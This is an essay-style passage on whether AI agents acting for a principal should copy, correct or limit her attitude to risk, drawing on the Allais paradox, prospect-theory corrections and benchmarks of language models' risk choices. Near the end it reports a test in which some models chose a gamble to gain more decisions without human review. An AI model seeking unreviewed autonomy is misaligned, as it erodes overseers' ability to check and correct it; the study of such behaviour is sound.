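The principal should hear both Savage's argument and Allais's before she answers, because an agent that presented only one would help to produce the attitude it reported. Humphrey and Kruse's results suggest that if she violated the principle and heard only Savage's argument, there would be about an even chance that she would stop. If her choices were consistent and she heard only Allais's argument, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that she would start violating the principle.

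The agent can also check that she understands independence by giving her a new pair of decisions and asking what someone who follows it would have to choose. If she gets this right and still stands by A and D, she isn't making a mistake in Nielsen and Rehbeck's sense. If she gets it wrong, her answer about A and D isn't yet good evidence of whether she accepts independence.

If she decides to change one of her choices, the agent needs to know which one she considers the mistake. She can become consistently cautious by switching from D to C, or consistently bold by switching from A to B. An agent that corrected her choices without asking would be choosing her attitude to risk.

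She may also leave the conflict unresolved, as people did in 47% of the laboratory cases involving independence. She could have no settled view, or she could be tired of the questions. In a version of the 2022 experiment with more conflicts to review, people left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved but 65% of their last ones. The agent would do better to ask about one pair of choices, and ask again a few weeks later, than to ask about twenty pairs in an afternoon.

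## Whether an agent should respect or correct the attitude

Suppose the principal has heard the arguments on both sides and still chooses A and D, or suppose that she is unconscious and nobody can ask her. Either way the agent has to choose for her, and it could follow one of four policies:

- Copying: choose as she would, using both her utilities and her probability weights.
- Plain expected utility: fit one vNM utility to her answers and maximize its expectation, even where she would choose differently.
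- Correcting: estimate her utilities and her weights separately, then keep the utilities and use the true probabilities in place of the weights.
- Limits: copy her attitude, but only within bounds that the developer sets.

### Copying her attitude

The main argument for copying the principal's risk attitude is autonomy. She lives with the results, and an agent that overrides her attitude for her own good interferes in her affairs without her consent. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the economists Glenn Harrison and Don Ross, who wrote in 2017 that anybody assessing welfare should recognize that people don't maximize expected utility. An economist who follows this advice uses a customer's actual weights to work out what an insurance policy is worth to her. According to Harrison and Ross, many welfare economists favour this approach mainly because they worry about paternalism. That worry is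 a reason to leave people's weights alone, but it doesn't show that the weights serve them well.

Buchak's defence of such weights would fill the gap. If it is reasonable for the principal to pursue what she wants by guaranteeing herself something moderately good, her weights are part of a sensible strategy.

This argument could also be used against copying a person's risk attitude, since an agent might be free to use a different strategy as long as it gets her what she wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser makes an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings and wins, leaving her slightly richer than safe investments would have. She has lost nothing if she cares only about the money, but if she also minds people taking risks with her savings, the bet was bad for her however it turned out.

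But the agent has to choose before it knows the result. At that point the bet offers a better average and a worse worst case, and nobody can call it a better way to get money for her without deciding how much each matters. Her attitude to risk is her own answer to that question. The agent therefore has a reason to follow her attitude, even if it is only a strategy, unless it can show that the strategy is a bad one.

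An agent can sometimes show a person that her own attitude to risk favours a different choice when she considers her risks together. With typical probability weights and a value linear in money, she pays £3 to insure against a 1% chance of losing £100. If she faces forty independent risks of this kind in a year, an agent that copies her choice each time spends £120 on premiums. But when she considers all forty together, the same weights make them only as bad as a certain loss of about £51, so she would rather have no insurance.

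Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar conflict in saving for retirement. A client who always picks the safe investment will almost certainly end up with much less, and she may also be cautious about her total savings. The agent can't copy both her caution about each choice and her caution about the total, and an instruction to do what she would do doesn't specify which to copy.

### Maximizing expected utility regardless

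If the money-pump arguments are sound, the principal ought to satisfy independence, and an agent that maximizes expected utility chooses as she ought to. It also treats her decisions consistently, so it would decide about the fortieth insurance policy in much the same way as the first.

The difficulty is finding the utility to maximize. Suppose the principal has a chronic illness, and let death have a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1. In a standard gamble, she finds living with her illness as good as an operation with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. Taken at face value, her answer gives the illness a utility of 0.90.

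Now suppose she needs emergency treatment and can choose between two drugs. One has a 50% chance of returning her to her present illness, the other has some chance of curing her, and either drug kills her if it fails. If she weights probabilities in the typical way, she will find the drugs equally good when the chance of a cure is about 26.5%. Taken at face value, this answer gives her illness a utility of 0.265/0.50, or 0.53. She can defend either figure equally well, and a doctor deciding whether to operate would need to know which to use.

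Expected utility theory rules out holding both of the common Allais preferences, but it doesn't say which to give up, as Thoma (2026) points out in *The precision fallacy*. Thoma suspects that often no psychological fact about a person settles whether the cautious or the bold way of making the preferences consistent better reflects her attitude to risk. The fallacy is to reason that because people ought to have precise, consistent preferences, an economist can measure them. An agent's principal may not have any such preferences until she settles on some.

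### Removing the weights from a standard gamble

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, propose correcting people's answers. They accept that these answers violate expected utility but keep it as the standard for good decisions. They use prospect theory to estimate how a person distorts probabilities and exaggerates losses, then calculate the person's utilities with both effects removed.

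For the patient, the first step is to ask what her 90% answer means if she weights probabilities. With 0 for death and 1 for full health, the operation is worth $w(0.9)$ to her, so that is the utility of her illness. With Tversky and Kahneman's typical weights for gains,

$$w(0.9) = \frac{0.9^{0.61}}{\bigl(0.9^{0.61} + 0.1^{0.61}\bigr)^{1/0.61}} \approx 0.71.$$

The corrected utility of her illness is therefore about 0.71 instead of 0.90. Her answer about the two drugs gives the same figure, because $w(0.265)/w(0.5)$ is also about 0.71. The best evidence for the method is that two answers that contradict each other at face value agree after the correction. In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that their corrections removed the discrepancies between two standard ways of measuring utility.

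This calculation leaves out loss aversion. If she measures outcomes from her present health, so that death is a loss and full health a gain, the typical parameters for losses reduce the figure further, to about 0.65.

The correction can have serious consequences. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain the method with the case of a physician who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's earlier answers to a survey. If the available operation has an 80% chance of success, a physician who accepts the corrected minimum of 71% operates, even though the patient had said that she wanted at least a 90% chance. The physician exposes her to a 20% risk of death that she would have refused, on the ground that her refusal would have been a mistake.

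According to Infante and colleagues, Bleichrodt and colleagues would rather interview the patient and let her reconsider her inconsistent answers, and they intend the calculation for cases where this is impossible. This order is sensible, but it means the correction is most likely to be used on people who can't object to it.

The correction also depends on parameters that may not be hers. If the exponent in her weighting function were 0.8 instead of 0.61, the corrected utility would be 0.84, and the physician should not operate. The 0.61 figure is a median from 25 graduate students, and Harrison and Swarthout conclude in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that the theory explains their own experimental data poorly.

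### Is there a rational self to recover?

Infante and colleagues object to reconstructing what people would choose if they reasoned without error. They think it relies on a picture of a perfectly rational person trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her decisions. Psychologists have studied the supposed shell in detail, but economists simply assume that the person inside has consistent preferences.

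To test this assumption, they imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like an ordinary man named Joe except that he has unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe picks cake or fruit, whichever is nearer the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects and taste of both, but this knowledge may not determine which is better for him. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does.

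With the same powers, the patient would know exactly what a 10% risk of death means and could calculate any average instantly. If she had demanded a 90% chance of a cure only because she found probabilities confusing, she might then accept a smaller one. But she might still think that the certainty of living with her illness is worth more than a probability-weighted average suggests, and better arithmetic wouldn't require her to give up that view.

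Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that defenders of correction can appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of assuming that a rational self is trapped inside her. The corrected preferences would then be ones she ought to have, whether or not they are already somewhere in her mind.

This answers the psychological objection but not Thoma's. The patient's attitudes would be consistent if she used 0.71 for her illness in every gamble, but also if she always used 0.90 or 0.53. The choice of 0.71 depends on the assumption that she should be risk-neutral in the utilities that prospect theory assigns to her. Thoma objects that economists who assume this bring in their own view of risk while claiming only to help people achieve their own aims. There may be good reasons to favour that view, but then the physician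 should give them rather than present 0.71 as what the patient really thinks.

### When a choice counts as improvable

An agent could avoid the argument about inner selves by correcting only choices that are clearly bad by the principal's own standards. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) calls a choice improvable if a planner who had the same information, fully knew the person's objectives and could pursue them perfectly would choose differently. The paper compares three ways of finding such choices in experiments with more than 4,000 subjects.

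One method is to check whether people misunderstood their options. By this test, neither the common ratio effect nor the refusal of small favourable bets indicated that people could have chosen better. But in riskless tasks, where Bernheim and colleagues could identify errors objectively, the test missed a substantial share of them, so it may have missed some in the lotteries too.

Another approach is to treat low confidence in a choice as a sign that it may be a mistake. Unexpectedly, this suggested that the choices that needed correcting were those that didn't show the common ratio effect or caution about small bets. However, people often reported low confidence because they weren't sure their choice would turn out well or because they found the options almost equally good, and neither is a reason to think they chose badly.

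The remaining method is to look for the same pattern in riskless tasks where it would be an obvious error, as Oprea did with his mirrors. His results suggested that both patterns were improvable, but some subjects thought the riskless tasks involved risk. When Bernheim and colleagues focused on people who understood the tasks, the patterns remained strong for lotteries and became much weaker in the riskless tasks.

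These results don't give the agent general grounds to correct the Allais choices, or even the common ratio effect, but they do support narrower corrections. If the patient demanded a 90% chance because she wrongly believed that the operation would leave her paralysed, the agent should tell her that it wouldn't and ask again. Bernheim and colleagues argue that wrongly flagging a good choice is worse than missing a bad one when the flags will be used to overrule people, and an agent has the same reason to be careful.

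### Limits, proxies and tools

A developer that chooses not to correct users' risk attitudes need not build agents that copy all of them. Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, list seven degrees of developer control. At one extreme, the agent predicts what each user would do and does it. At the other, every user gets an agent with the same fixed attitude. In between, the developer can rule out unreasonable attitudes, start with a default that adapts partly to the user, copy the attitudes common in the user's demographic group, let users choose from several agents, or make one agent more cautious in some situations than in others.

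One proposal groups the possible designs around two models. A proxy agent represents its user, as an attorney or a personal assistant does, so it should take risks as she would. If it sends emails and arranges meetings in her name, people will treat its choices as hers. An off-the-shelf tool exists to get good results, and its developer sets its risk attitude or offers a few to choose from.

Their example of a tool is a menu of investment portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. In a hypothetical record from 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $892,000 in the aggressive one, but their largest losses were 14% and 44% respectively. A customer can compare these figures without knowing about weighting functions. The menu has no all-share portfolio, so the broker also limits the customer's choices.

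The distinction between a proxy and a tool is useful, but one agent can be both. The principal may want the agent to act as a proxy when it decides on her behalf whether to accept an operation, and as a tool when it chooses among forty small insurance policies. The choice of role depends on whether she cares about how the agent takes the risk or only about the results.

Limits on what an agent will do have an advantage over correcting a person's risk attitude, because they needn't override anybody. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all her savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help her do it. An agent can likewise decline to place the order, which leaves her free to place it herself, instead of correcting her attitude by buying something else with her money.

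The developer also has duties. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish negligence, which is failing to find out about a risk, from recklessness, which is knowing about it and not taking adequate precautions. To avoid negligence, a developer should test how agents with different attitudes perform and publish the results. For an agent that books flights, the results could include how many flights its users missed and how long they waited in airports. To avoid recklessness, the developer may have to withhold an agent that would put a user's entire savings into lottery tickets, even if she asked for one.

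The developer decides which risk attitudes count as reasonable, and a company that fears lawsuits may set limits to protect itself and call them protection for the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues also worry that a few companies would make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. Users keep most of those decisions if the limits exclude only extreme attitudes, but permitting only a narrow range is hard to distinguish from choosing for them.

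### The policies on three cases

The policies agree more often than you would expect from their defenders' arguments, so it helps to compare them on the same three decisions: the £3 insurance, the operation with an 80% chance of success, and a car journey that puts somebody else at risk.

The last case develops an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, in which an autonomous car drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because its passenger is very anxious about being late. Suppose normal driving gives her a 95% chance of arriving on time. Speeding gives her a 99.9% chance of arriving on time and a 0.1% chance that the car injures a pedestrian. On a scale where arriving late but safely is 0, she values being on time at 1 and injuring somebody at −30.

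With the typical weights, normal driving is worth 0.79 to her and speeding is worth 0.977 − 0.0084 × 30, or about 0.72, so an agent that copies her weights will drive normally. With the true probabilities, normal driving is worth 0.95 and speeding is worth 0.999 − 0.030 = 0.969, so an agent that ignores her weights will speed.

| | £3 insurance | 80% operation | speeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| copying | buys | refuses | drives normally |
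| plain expected utility | declines | refuses with 0.90, accepts with 0.53 | speeds, if it uses the same values |
| correcting | declines | accepts | speeds |
| limits | buys | refuses | drives normally |

The insurance is the easiest case for correction. With £10,000 and the square-root utility, an expected-utility maximizer would pay less than a penny above the expected loss of £1. If the agent declines the policy, the principal saves £2 on average and loses £100 at worst. If she has asked it to look after her household budget, it could reasonably suggest going without insurance for small losses. But if she enjoys not having to think about such losses, £2 may be a fair price, and buying the policy does little harm.

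The operation is different because she can't average its result with anything else. Correcting her attitude would mean using an estimate of her weights to justify a risk she said she wouldn't take. A developer's limits shouldn't move the agent towards consent either. If she demanded a 99.9% chance of success, the agent could decline to decide and leave the matter to her and her doctor, but it shouldn't authorize surgery on the grounds that it found her too cautious.

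In the car example, respecting her weights protects the pedestrian only because she gives extra weight to a small risk of injuring somebody and cares enough about the injury. If she valued injuring somebody at −10, the copying agent would speed too. The pedestrian has not agreed to bear a risk for her punctuality, and under all three policies based only on the principal, his safety matters only as much as it does to her. The developer should therefore prohibit the speeding whatever her attitude to risk and however well her utilities are known.

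### When nobody knows the principal's attitude

An agent often has to act before it has learned anything about its principal. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite Buchak's proposal that in such cases the agent should choose as if the person had the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless it knows that her attitude is different. When an agent chooses for a group, Buchak would have it defer to the most cautious reasonable member.

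Her example is a driver who finds that the seatbelts in the back of her car don't work. She needs her passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to leave late because she stopped to repair the belts, even if all of them would have preferred to leave on time.

Most people would agree about the seatbelts. But Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule treats exposing someone to a loss as worse than depriving her of a chance to gain, which already assumes a strong aversion to risk. A client whose adviser is too cautious also has grounds for complaint, because she loses possible income.

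The example also favours caution unusually strongly, since being a little late does the passengers very little harm. Suppose instead that reasonable patients demand anything from a 70% to a 95% chance of success before they accept the operation. Under Buchak's rule, an agent acting for an unknown patient would refuse a 90% chance, even if nine patients in ten would have accepted it. A patient who would have accepted then stays ill because somebody else might have been more cautious. The rule is a good default when the safe option does little harm and the agent can reverse its choice later, but a poor one when refusing does serious harm.

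Thoma (2023), as summarized by Clatterbuck and colleagues, distinguishes three views of taking risks for another person. On the deferential view, the chooser should adopt the other person's attitude to risk as far as possible. On a second view, the chooser must adopt some particular attitude, whatever either person prefers. On the permissive view, the chooser may adopt any reasonable attitude, including their own.

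An agent that knows nothing about the principal can't defer to the principal's attitude to risk, and Buchak's rule is one way to specify which attitude it must use instead. The permissive view gives human advisers some discretion, so a doctor, for instance, doesn't have to order every test that an anxious patient wants. The view is harder to apply to an AI, whose attitude to risk comes from its developer. If the AI uses that attitude for millions of strangers, the developer needs a better justification than that the choice was reasonable.

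How people choose for each other doesn't settle whether an agent should respect or correct someone's attitude to risk. Experiments comparing the risks people take for themselves with those they take for others have had mixed results, and people aren't always more careful with somebody else's money or health. Even a clear pattern would only describe what human proxies do. They may take more risk for others because they don't bear the losses, or less because they fear blame, and an agent has no reason to imitate either tendency.

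### Asking first, and disclosing a correction

If the principal is available, the agent should ask her before correcting her attitude to risk. It could tell the patient that she wanted at least a 90% chance of success, that people often give a 90% chance less weight than they should, and that a standard correction would lower her requirement to about 71%. Then it could ask whether she would accept the 80% operation. If she says no, the agent should put her answer about this decision ahead of an estimate of her probability weights.

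Asking also helps when the principal's attitude is unsettled. Thoma notes that an economist could ask people to make their preferences precise, though this is impractical for a whole population. It is much more practical for an agent that talks to one person. But a principal who settles on a figure because the agent asked for one may still have no firm view, so the agent should let her change it.

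The unconscious patient can't answer questions now, so if her survey included one close to the present decision, the agent should follow the answer she gave. Her 90% requirement therefore rules out the 80% operation, and her answer about the two drugs should guide the choice between them. For decisions unlike any she was asked about, her estimated weights can still help the agent predict what she would choose. The agent can estimate those weights as Bleichrodt and colleagues do without going on to correct her choices for them.

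The agent should disclose any correction it makes, along with the choice it would have made otherwise, so that the principal can reverse it. Thoma asks for the same disclosure from economists who add their own values to a measure of welfare. In the insurance example, it would be enough for the agent to report in one line of a monthly summary that it declined four policies she would probably have bought, saving £12 in premiums and leaving her exposed to four possible losses of £100.

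When an agent asks for consent matters as much as what it asks. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian 0.2 seconds after sounding an alert, and prosecutors charged only the test driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't try to escape liability by asking users to approve a plan at the last moment. To get the patient's consent to a corrected figure, the agent needs to ask while she still has time to talk to her doctor and refuse.

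## Learning a principal's risk attitude and acting on it

To follow the principal's attitude to risk, the agent first has to learn it. Suppose she says that an even chance of £100 or nothing is worth £42 to her. This is cautious, since the gamble pays £50 on average, but at least two kinds of principal would give the same answer. One maximizes expected utility, and her utility for £$x$ is $x^{0.8}$. The other values money linearly but gives probabilities the typical weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, so a 50% chance counts as 42%. Their answers to other questions are very different:

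| | curved utility, no weighting | straight utility, typical weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of £100 | £42 | £42 |
| 99% chance of £100 | £98.75 | £91.16 |
| 1% chance of £100 | £0.32 | £5.53 |

The first principal would pay up to £1.25 to remove a 1% risk of missing out on the £100, and the second would pay up to £8.84. If somebody offers this insurance for £5, the agent can't tell from the £42 answer whether to buy it.

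Varying the probability separates these two principals. To distinguish someone who squares probabilities and values money linearly from an expected-utility maximizer with a square-root utility, the agent also needs gambles with two prizes, like those in the trade-off method. A coin toss for £100 or £25 is worth £43.75 to the first and £56.25 to the second.

### What a finite record can show

The vNM theorem assumes we know the principal's preference between any two lotteries, but a real agent has only a finite list of the principal's choices. Lim and Strzalecki (2026) show in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* that such a list can satisfy all the vNM axioms even though no utility function fits it.

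Suppose, for example, that the agent's record contains only the principal's Allais choices, A over B and D over C. Independence rules out this pair only by way of a third choice, between a sure million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which the agent never offered her. A program that checks only the recorded choices against the axioms will therefore find no violation. To find the contradiction, it would have to work out what independence implies about choices she hasn't made.

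A better test is to subtract the probabilities. Going from B to A takes 1 percentage point from winning nothing and 10 from $5 million, and adds 11 to $1 million. Going from D to C makes the same changes. Expected utility is linear in probability, so the changes must improve both lotteries or neither. Lim and Strzalecki call this condition strong independence. It also applies when one set of changes is a scaled-down copy of the other, as in the common ratio effect.

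A longer record of choices can be inconsistent with expected utility even when any two of the choices are compatible. For example, suppose the principal prefers £10 for sure to a 50% chance of £20, £20 for sure to a 60% chance of £30, and a 30% chance of £30 to £10 for sure. Let nothing have a utility of 0 and £30 a utility of 1. The second choice implies that the utility of £20 is above 0.6. The first then implies that the utility of £10 is above 0.3, but the third implies that it is below 0.3.

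In 1975 Peter Fishburn found a general condition for whether a utility function fits a record of choices. For each choice, the rejected lottery's probability of each outcome is subtracted from the chosen lottery's. A utility function fits the record exactly when no weighted average of these differences is zero for every outcome. In the Allais record the two differences are opposites, so their average is zero and no utility function fits. Linear programming can run this test quickly, and it either finds utilities that fit all the choices or proves that none exist.

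But the test is useless if the agent draws the prizes at random from a continuous range. Lim and Strzalecki prove that the answers will then almost surely be consistent with expected utility, whatever people choose and however many questions they answer, because each question introduces new prizes whose utilities can be chosen to fit the answer.

The largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, choices13k, uses random questions of this kind. None of the 4,741 participants who answered at least two questions could have violated expected utility, whatever they chose. When Lim and Strzalecki also required utility to increase with money, 2,035 participants had faced questions that could reveal a violation, and 414 of them committed one. Even this stricter test can't detect the Allais pattern in random questions. Lim and Strzalecki add that a machine-learning model trained on such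 data can't distinguish expected utility from its rivals.

An agent that only watches the principal's everyday decisions will nearly always find some utility function that fits them, perhaps one with absurd rises and falls, because the exact outcomes seldom recur. If the agent requires a smooth curve, a poor fit might mean only that it assumed the wrong shape. A more direct approach is to ask the principal a few questions that reuse the same outcomes, as Allais did.

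Well-chosen questions also reduce the problem of noise. One of Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio questions offers a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. Lim and Strzalecki would replace the 80% chance with a lottery that pays 4,000 with probability 0.20, 3,000 with probability 0.75 and otherwise nothing. The two options then differ in expected utility by the same amount as in the scaled-down pair. The noisy expected-utility maximizer who seemed to show the common ratio effect would now take the safer option 60% of the time in both pairs. A clear difference between the pairs would be evidence against expected utility, provided that her errors are equally large in both. Lim and Strzalecki acknowledge that some people who violate expected utility will still show no such difference.

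### Watching, asking and offering lotteries

The third paper in Clatterbuck and colleagues' report compares three ways to teach an agent its user's attitude to risk. The agent can imitate what the user does, follow a description of her attitude in a prompt, or learn a model of her preferences from her choices between options. Clatterbuck and colleagues favour the first two, mainly because they distrust answers about hypothetical lotteries. When Charles Holt and Susan Laury paid people real money, people took fewer risks than they had said they would. In a later review, Holt and Laury found that even which people appear most cautious depends on the lottery method used.

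Asking people how willing they are to take risks is much simpler and seems more reliable. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues surveyed about 22,000 Germans and found that the answers give a fairly good estimate of people's general attitude to risk. People's reports of their traffic offences, smoking and choice of job also predicted how much risk they took in experiments with real money. Attitudes varied between areas such as driving, health and finance, but a single factor explained about 60% of the variation.

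Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent start by asking its user to rate her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. If she answers 0 or 1, it gets her to the airport six hours before an international flight. It allows three hours if she answers 4 to 6, and one hour if she answers 9 or 10. The agent then adjusts to her behaviour, but only within the same kind of decision, so if it learns that she likes to arrive late at airports, it doesn't make riskier investments for her. Because finer measurement is hard, they prefer tools with a few preset risk attitudes to proxies that copy each user's attitude exactly.

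This is a sensible way to set a default, but it doesn't solve the identification problem. The two principals who value the coin toss at £42 might both rate themselves 4 out of 10, yet one would pay seven times as much as the other to remove a 1% risk.

A person's past choices also reflect her beliefs, not only her attitude to risk. Somebody who arrives at the airport six hours early may be very cautious, or she may wrongly think the security queue takes four hours. An agent that imitates her would copy that mistake, so it should ask what delays she expects. It may also misread her choices if it doesn't know which alternatives she considered.

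Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that any formal theory of risk fits everybody, or even one person at all times, so they would rather let the agent learn from data without assuming a theory. Lim and Strzalecki's result limits this approach, because unplanned data may contain no evidence about whether the principal violates expected utility. The agent still needs some designed questions, which it can base on decisions it will make for her. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, one itinerary takes 14 hours with probability 0.4 and otherwise 16, and another takes 8 hours with probability 0.4 and otherwise 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so her choice shows how she feels about variation in travel time. To learn about rare risks, the agent could ask a similar question about a 1% chance of missing the connection.

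### From her attitude to the agent's choices

Even if the agent knows the principal's risk attitude, the usual training method can't reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and learns the policy with the highest expected total reward. If each final outcome has a fixed reward, the reward works as a vNM utility, and the best policy satisfies independence. The developer can make the reward a curved function of money, but no function of money makes the system choose both A and D.

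The developer could instead reward the choice itself, before anybody knows the result. People might give a high score to taking the sure million. Such scores can represent any ranking of lotteries, including the Allais one, but the system has to predict from the scored examples how people would score new lotteries.

Another option is to change what the system maximizes, as Prashanth L.A. and colleagues (2016) did in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*. Their method runs a policy many times, sorts the results from worst to best and weights each result by its rank. It then changes the policy slightly and repeats the process, moving in whichever direction raises the prospect-theory value.

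Suppose four runs of a policy bring in £0, £20, £60 and £100, which is £45 on average. If the principal values money linearly and squares the probability of receiving at least each amount, the weights from worst to best are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so the policy is worth £23.75 to her. She would prefer a policy that always brings in £30, and a method that uses her weights would choose it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the first policy because it has the higher average.

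The system needs many runs to accurately value policies with rare outcomes. An outcome with a 1% chance has about a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs, but under typical probability weighting it can be weighted as more than 5%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also build a plan backwards, finding the best action at each later stage first. This method fails for someone who weights probabilities and, as in the two-stage Allais decision, would later want to abandon her plan. A system that optimizes the whole plan and then carries it out behaves like a resolute chooser, while one that optimizes again at every stage behaves like a naive chooser.

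Much of the other early work used risk attitudes to predict people's behaviour. In 2017, Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues developed risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a person's actions to infer what she wants and how cautious she is. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), Minae Kwon and colleagues gave robots a prospect-theory model for predicting their human partners' choices.

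KTO, a method that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains language models on responses people have marked as good or bad. Like prospect theory, it measures gains and losses from a reference point, but it leaves out probability weighting. Its gains and losses also concern the quality of responses, so the training doesn't teach a model anyone's attitude to lotteries.

More recent researchers have tried to change the risk attitudes of already trained models. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 that makes language models express a chosen risk profile, and compares two ways of making a small model, Qwen3, choose as if it were afraid. When the prompt described fear, the model almost never gambled, however good the odds. Adding a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activity increased its caution more gradually,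 and that caution still depended on the payoffs, but the effect was less reliable. Fear isn't the same as caution, but a developer who writes a principal's attitude into a prompt should test how much the prompt changes the agent's choices.

The identification problem arises here too. Tak and colleagues describe the model's choices with a utility $x^{\rho}$ and a weighting function $w(p) = \exp[-\beta(-\ln p)^{\alpha}]$. In this theory, the certainty equivalent of a chance $p$ of winning $G$ is

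$$G\,\exp\!\left[-\frac{\beta}{\rho}\,(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\right],$$

so these answers reveal only the ratio of $\beta$ to $\rho$. Fear changed the estimates of both the utility and the weights, but certainty equivalents for single prizes can't show how much of the extra caution belongs to each.

### What language models do by default

An agent built on a language model may have a risk attitude of its own. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. In the basic prompt, they asked which option was better for the model, without telling it to maximize its tokens. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

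Mikaelson and colleagues treat an estimate of 9.49 as risk neutral, although the gamble pays 10 tokens on average. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that rejects 9 tokens and accepts 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5.

Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its answers depended more on how the experimenters asked. Showing it all the sure amounts together instead of separately changed its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens. The same change had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. The paper's figures measure variation, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the text calls it "substantially more stable" than the others.

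Mikaelson and colleagues also examined the models' explanations of their choices. Most older models calculated the average payoff correctly but went against it because of the scenario more often than newer models, which tend to calculate it and act on it. Among replies that chose the higher average, the share that ignored the scenario entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not describe what caused the choices.

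A model that maximizes the average number of tokens may not be maximizing anyone's expected utility. In one scenario, a pension fund for teachers can earn a steady 6% a year or take an even chance of 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. Opus 5 chose the steady return, arguing that a shortfall would hurt the teachers more than a surplus would help them. This is an argument for a concave utility function, and an expected-utility maximizer could accept it.

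GPT-5.6 and Gemini were also cautious about the pension fund, but in most other scenarios they compared averages. In one scenario, an AI could either make a fixed share of decisions without human review or take a gamble with a higher average share. GPT-5.6 and Gemini treated unreviewed decisions as something to maximize and chose the gamble. Opus 5 rejected a similar gamble because it didn't regard more autonomy as a goal.

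In another test, all four of the newer models became more cautious as the stakes rose. When the average value of a gamble increased from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value that Opus 5 and Gemini would give up for certainty grew from about 5% to 15%. The share grew from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6. The prompt stated the average value of each gamble but didn't tell the model to maximize it.

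Each of these gambles paid either half or one and a half times its average. Someone with a linear utility and a fixed weighting function would give up the same percentage at every scale, so the increase suggests either a utility that curves more sharply for large sums or weights that change with the stakes. All the tests used even odds, so they don't show how these models would treat a 1% risk.

### Stories, axioms and unknown odds

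Older models' choices between gambles depended strongly on the story around them. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models three options with the same average payoff, framed as gains in one version and as losses in another. In a story about a championship game, the models took the safest option 89% of the time when the teams were level and the riskiest 86% of the time when their own team was behind. The effect reversed in a story about changing careers, where the models took the safest option 42% of the time in the gains version and 87% in the losses version. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 only the mathematics, the framing effects disappeared.

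Payne interprets the championship result as prospect theory, but the two versions differ in substance as well as wording. In the first, the scores are level with two minutes left, and the safe option guarantees a half-point lead, which is enough to win. In the second, the team is 15 points behind, and the safe option only stops it from falling another half point behind. A coach who cares only about winning has good reason to play safe in the first version but not in the second, so the result is weak evidence of a human-like attitude to losses.

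Payne also found little connection between how often a model calculated expected values and how strongly the framing affected it. This fits Mikaelson and colleagues' finding that older models often did the calculation but then chose according to the story.

Tak and colleagues tested models on the four vNM axioms and found that the models satisfied them more often when they reasoned before answering. Some tasks gave the model an explicit goal, and a good score on those may only mean that the model can follow an instruction and do the arithmetic. But Tak and colleagues report that reasoning models also maximize expected gains when nobody tells them to. By Lim and Strzalecki's argument, even a perfect score on a finite set of questions wouldn't prove that a model has a vNM utility.

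With reasoning switched on, Qwen3's choices closely followed average payoffs when the odds were given, and its estimated utility and probability weights were almost linear. But like most people facing Ellsberg's two urns, it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to a bet on an unknown mixture. An agent with this preference might avoid ambiguous options even when its principal doesn't mind ambiguity.

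### When the model chooses for a user

Mikaelson and colleagues also had models choose on behalf of a human, by estimating what the user would prefer. Some models became much more cautious:

| certainty equivalent, in tokens | for itself | for a human | for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
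| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B, like GPT-5.6, made no reliable distinction between the three.

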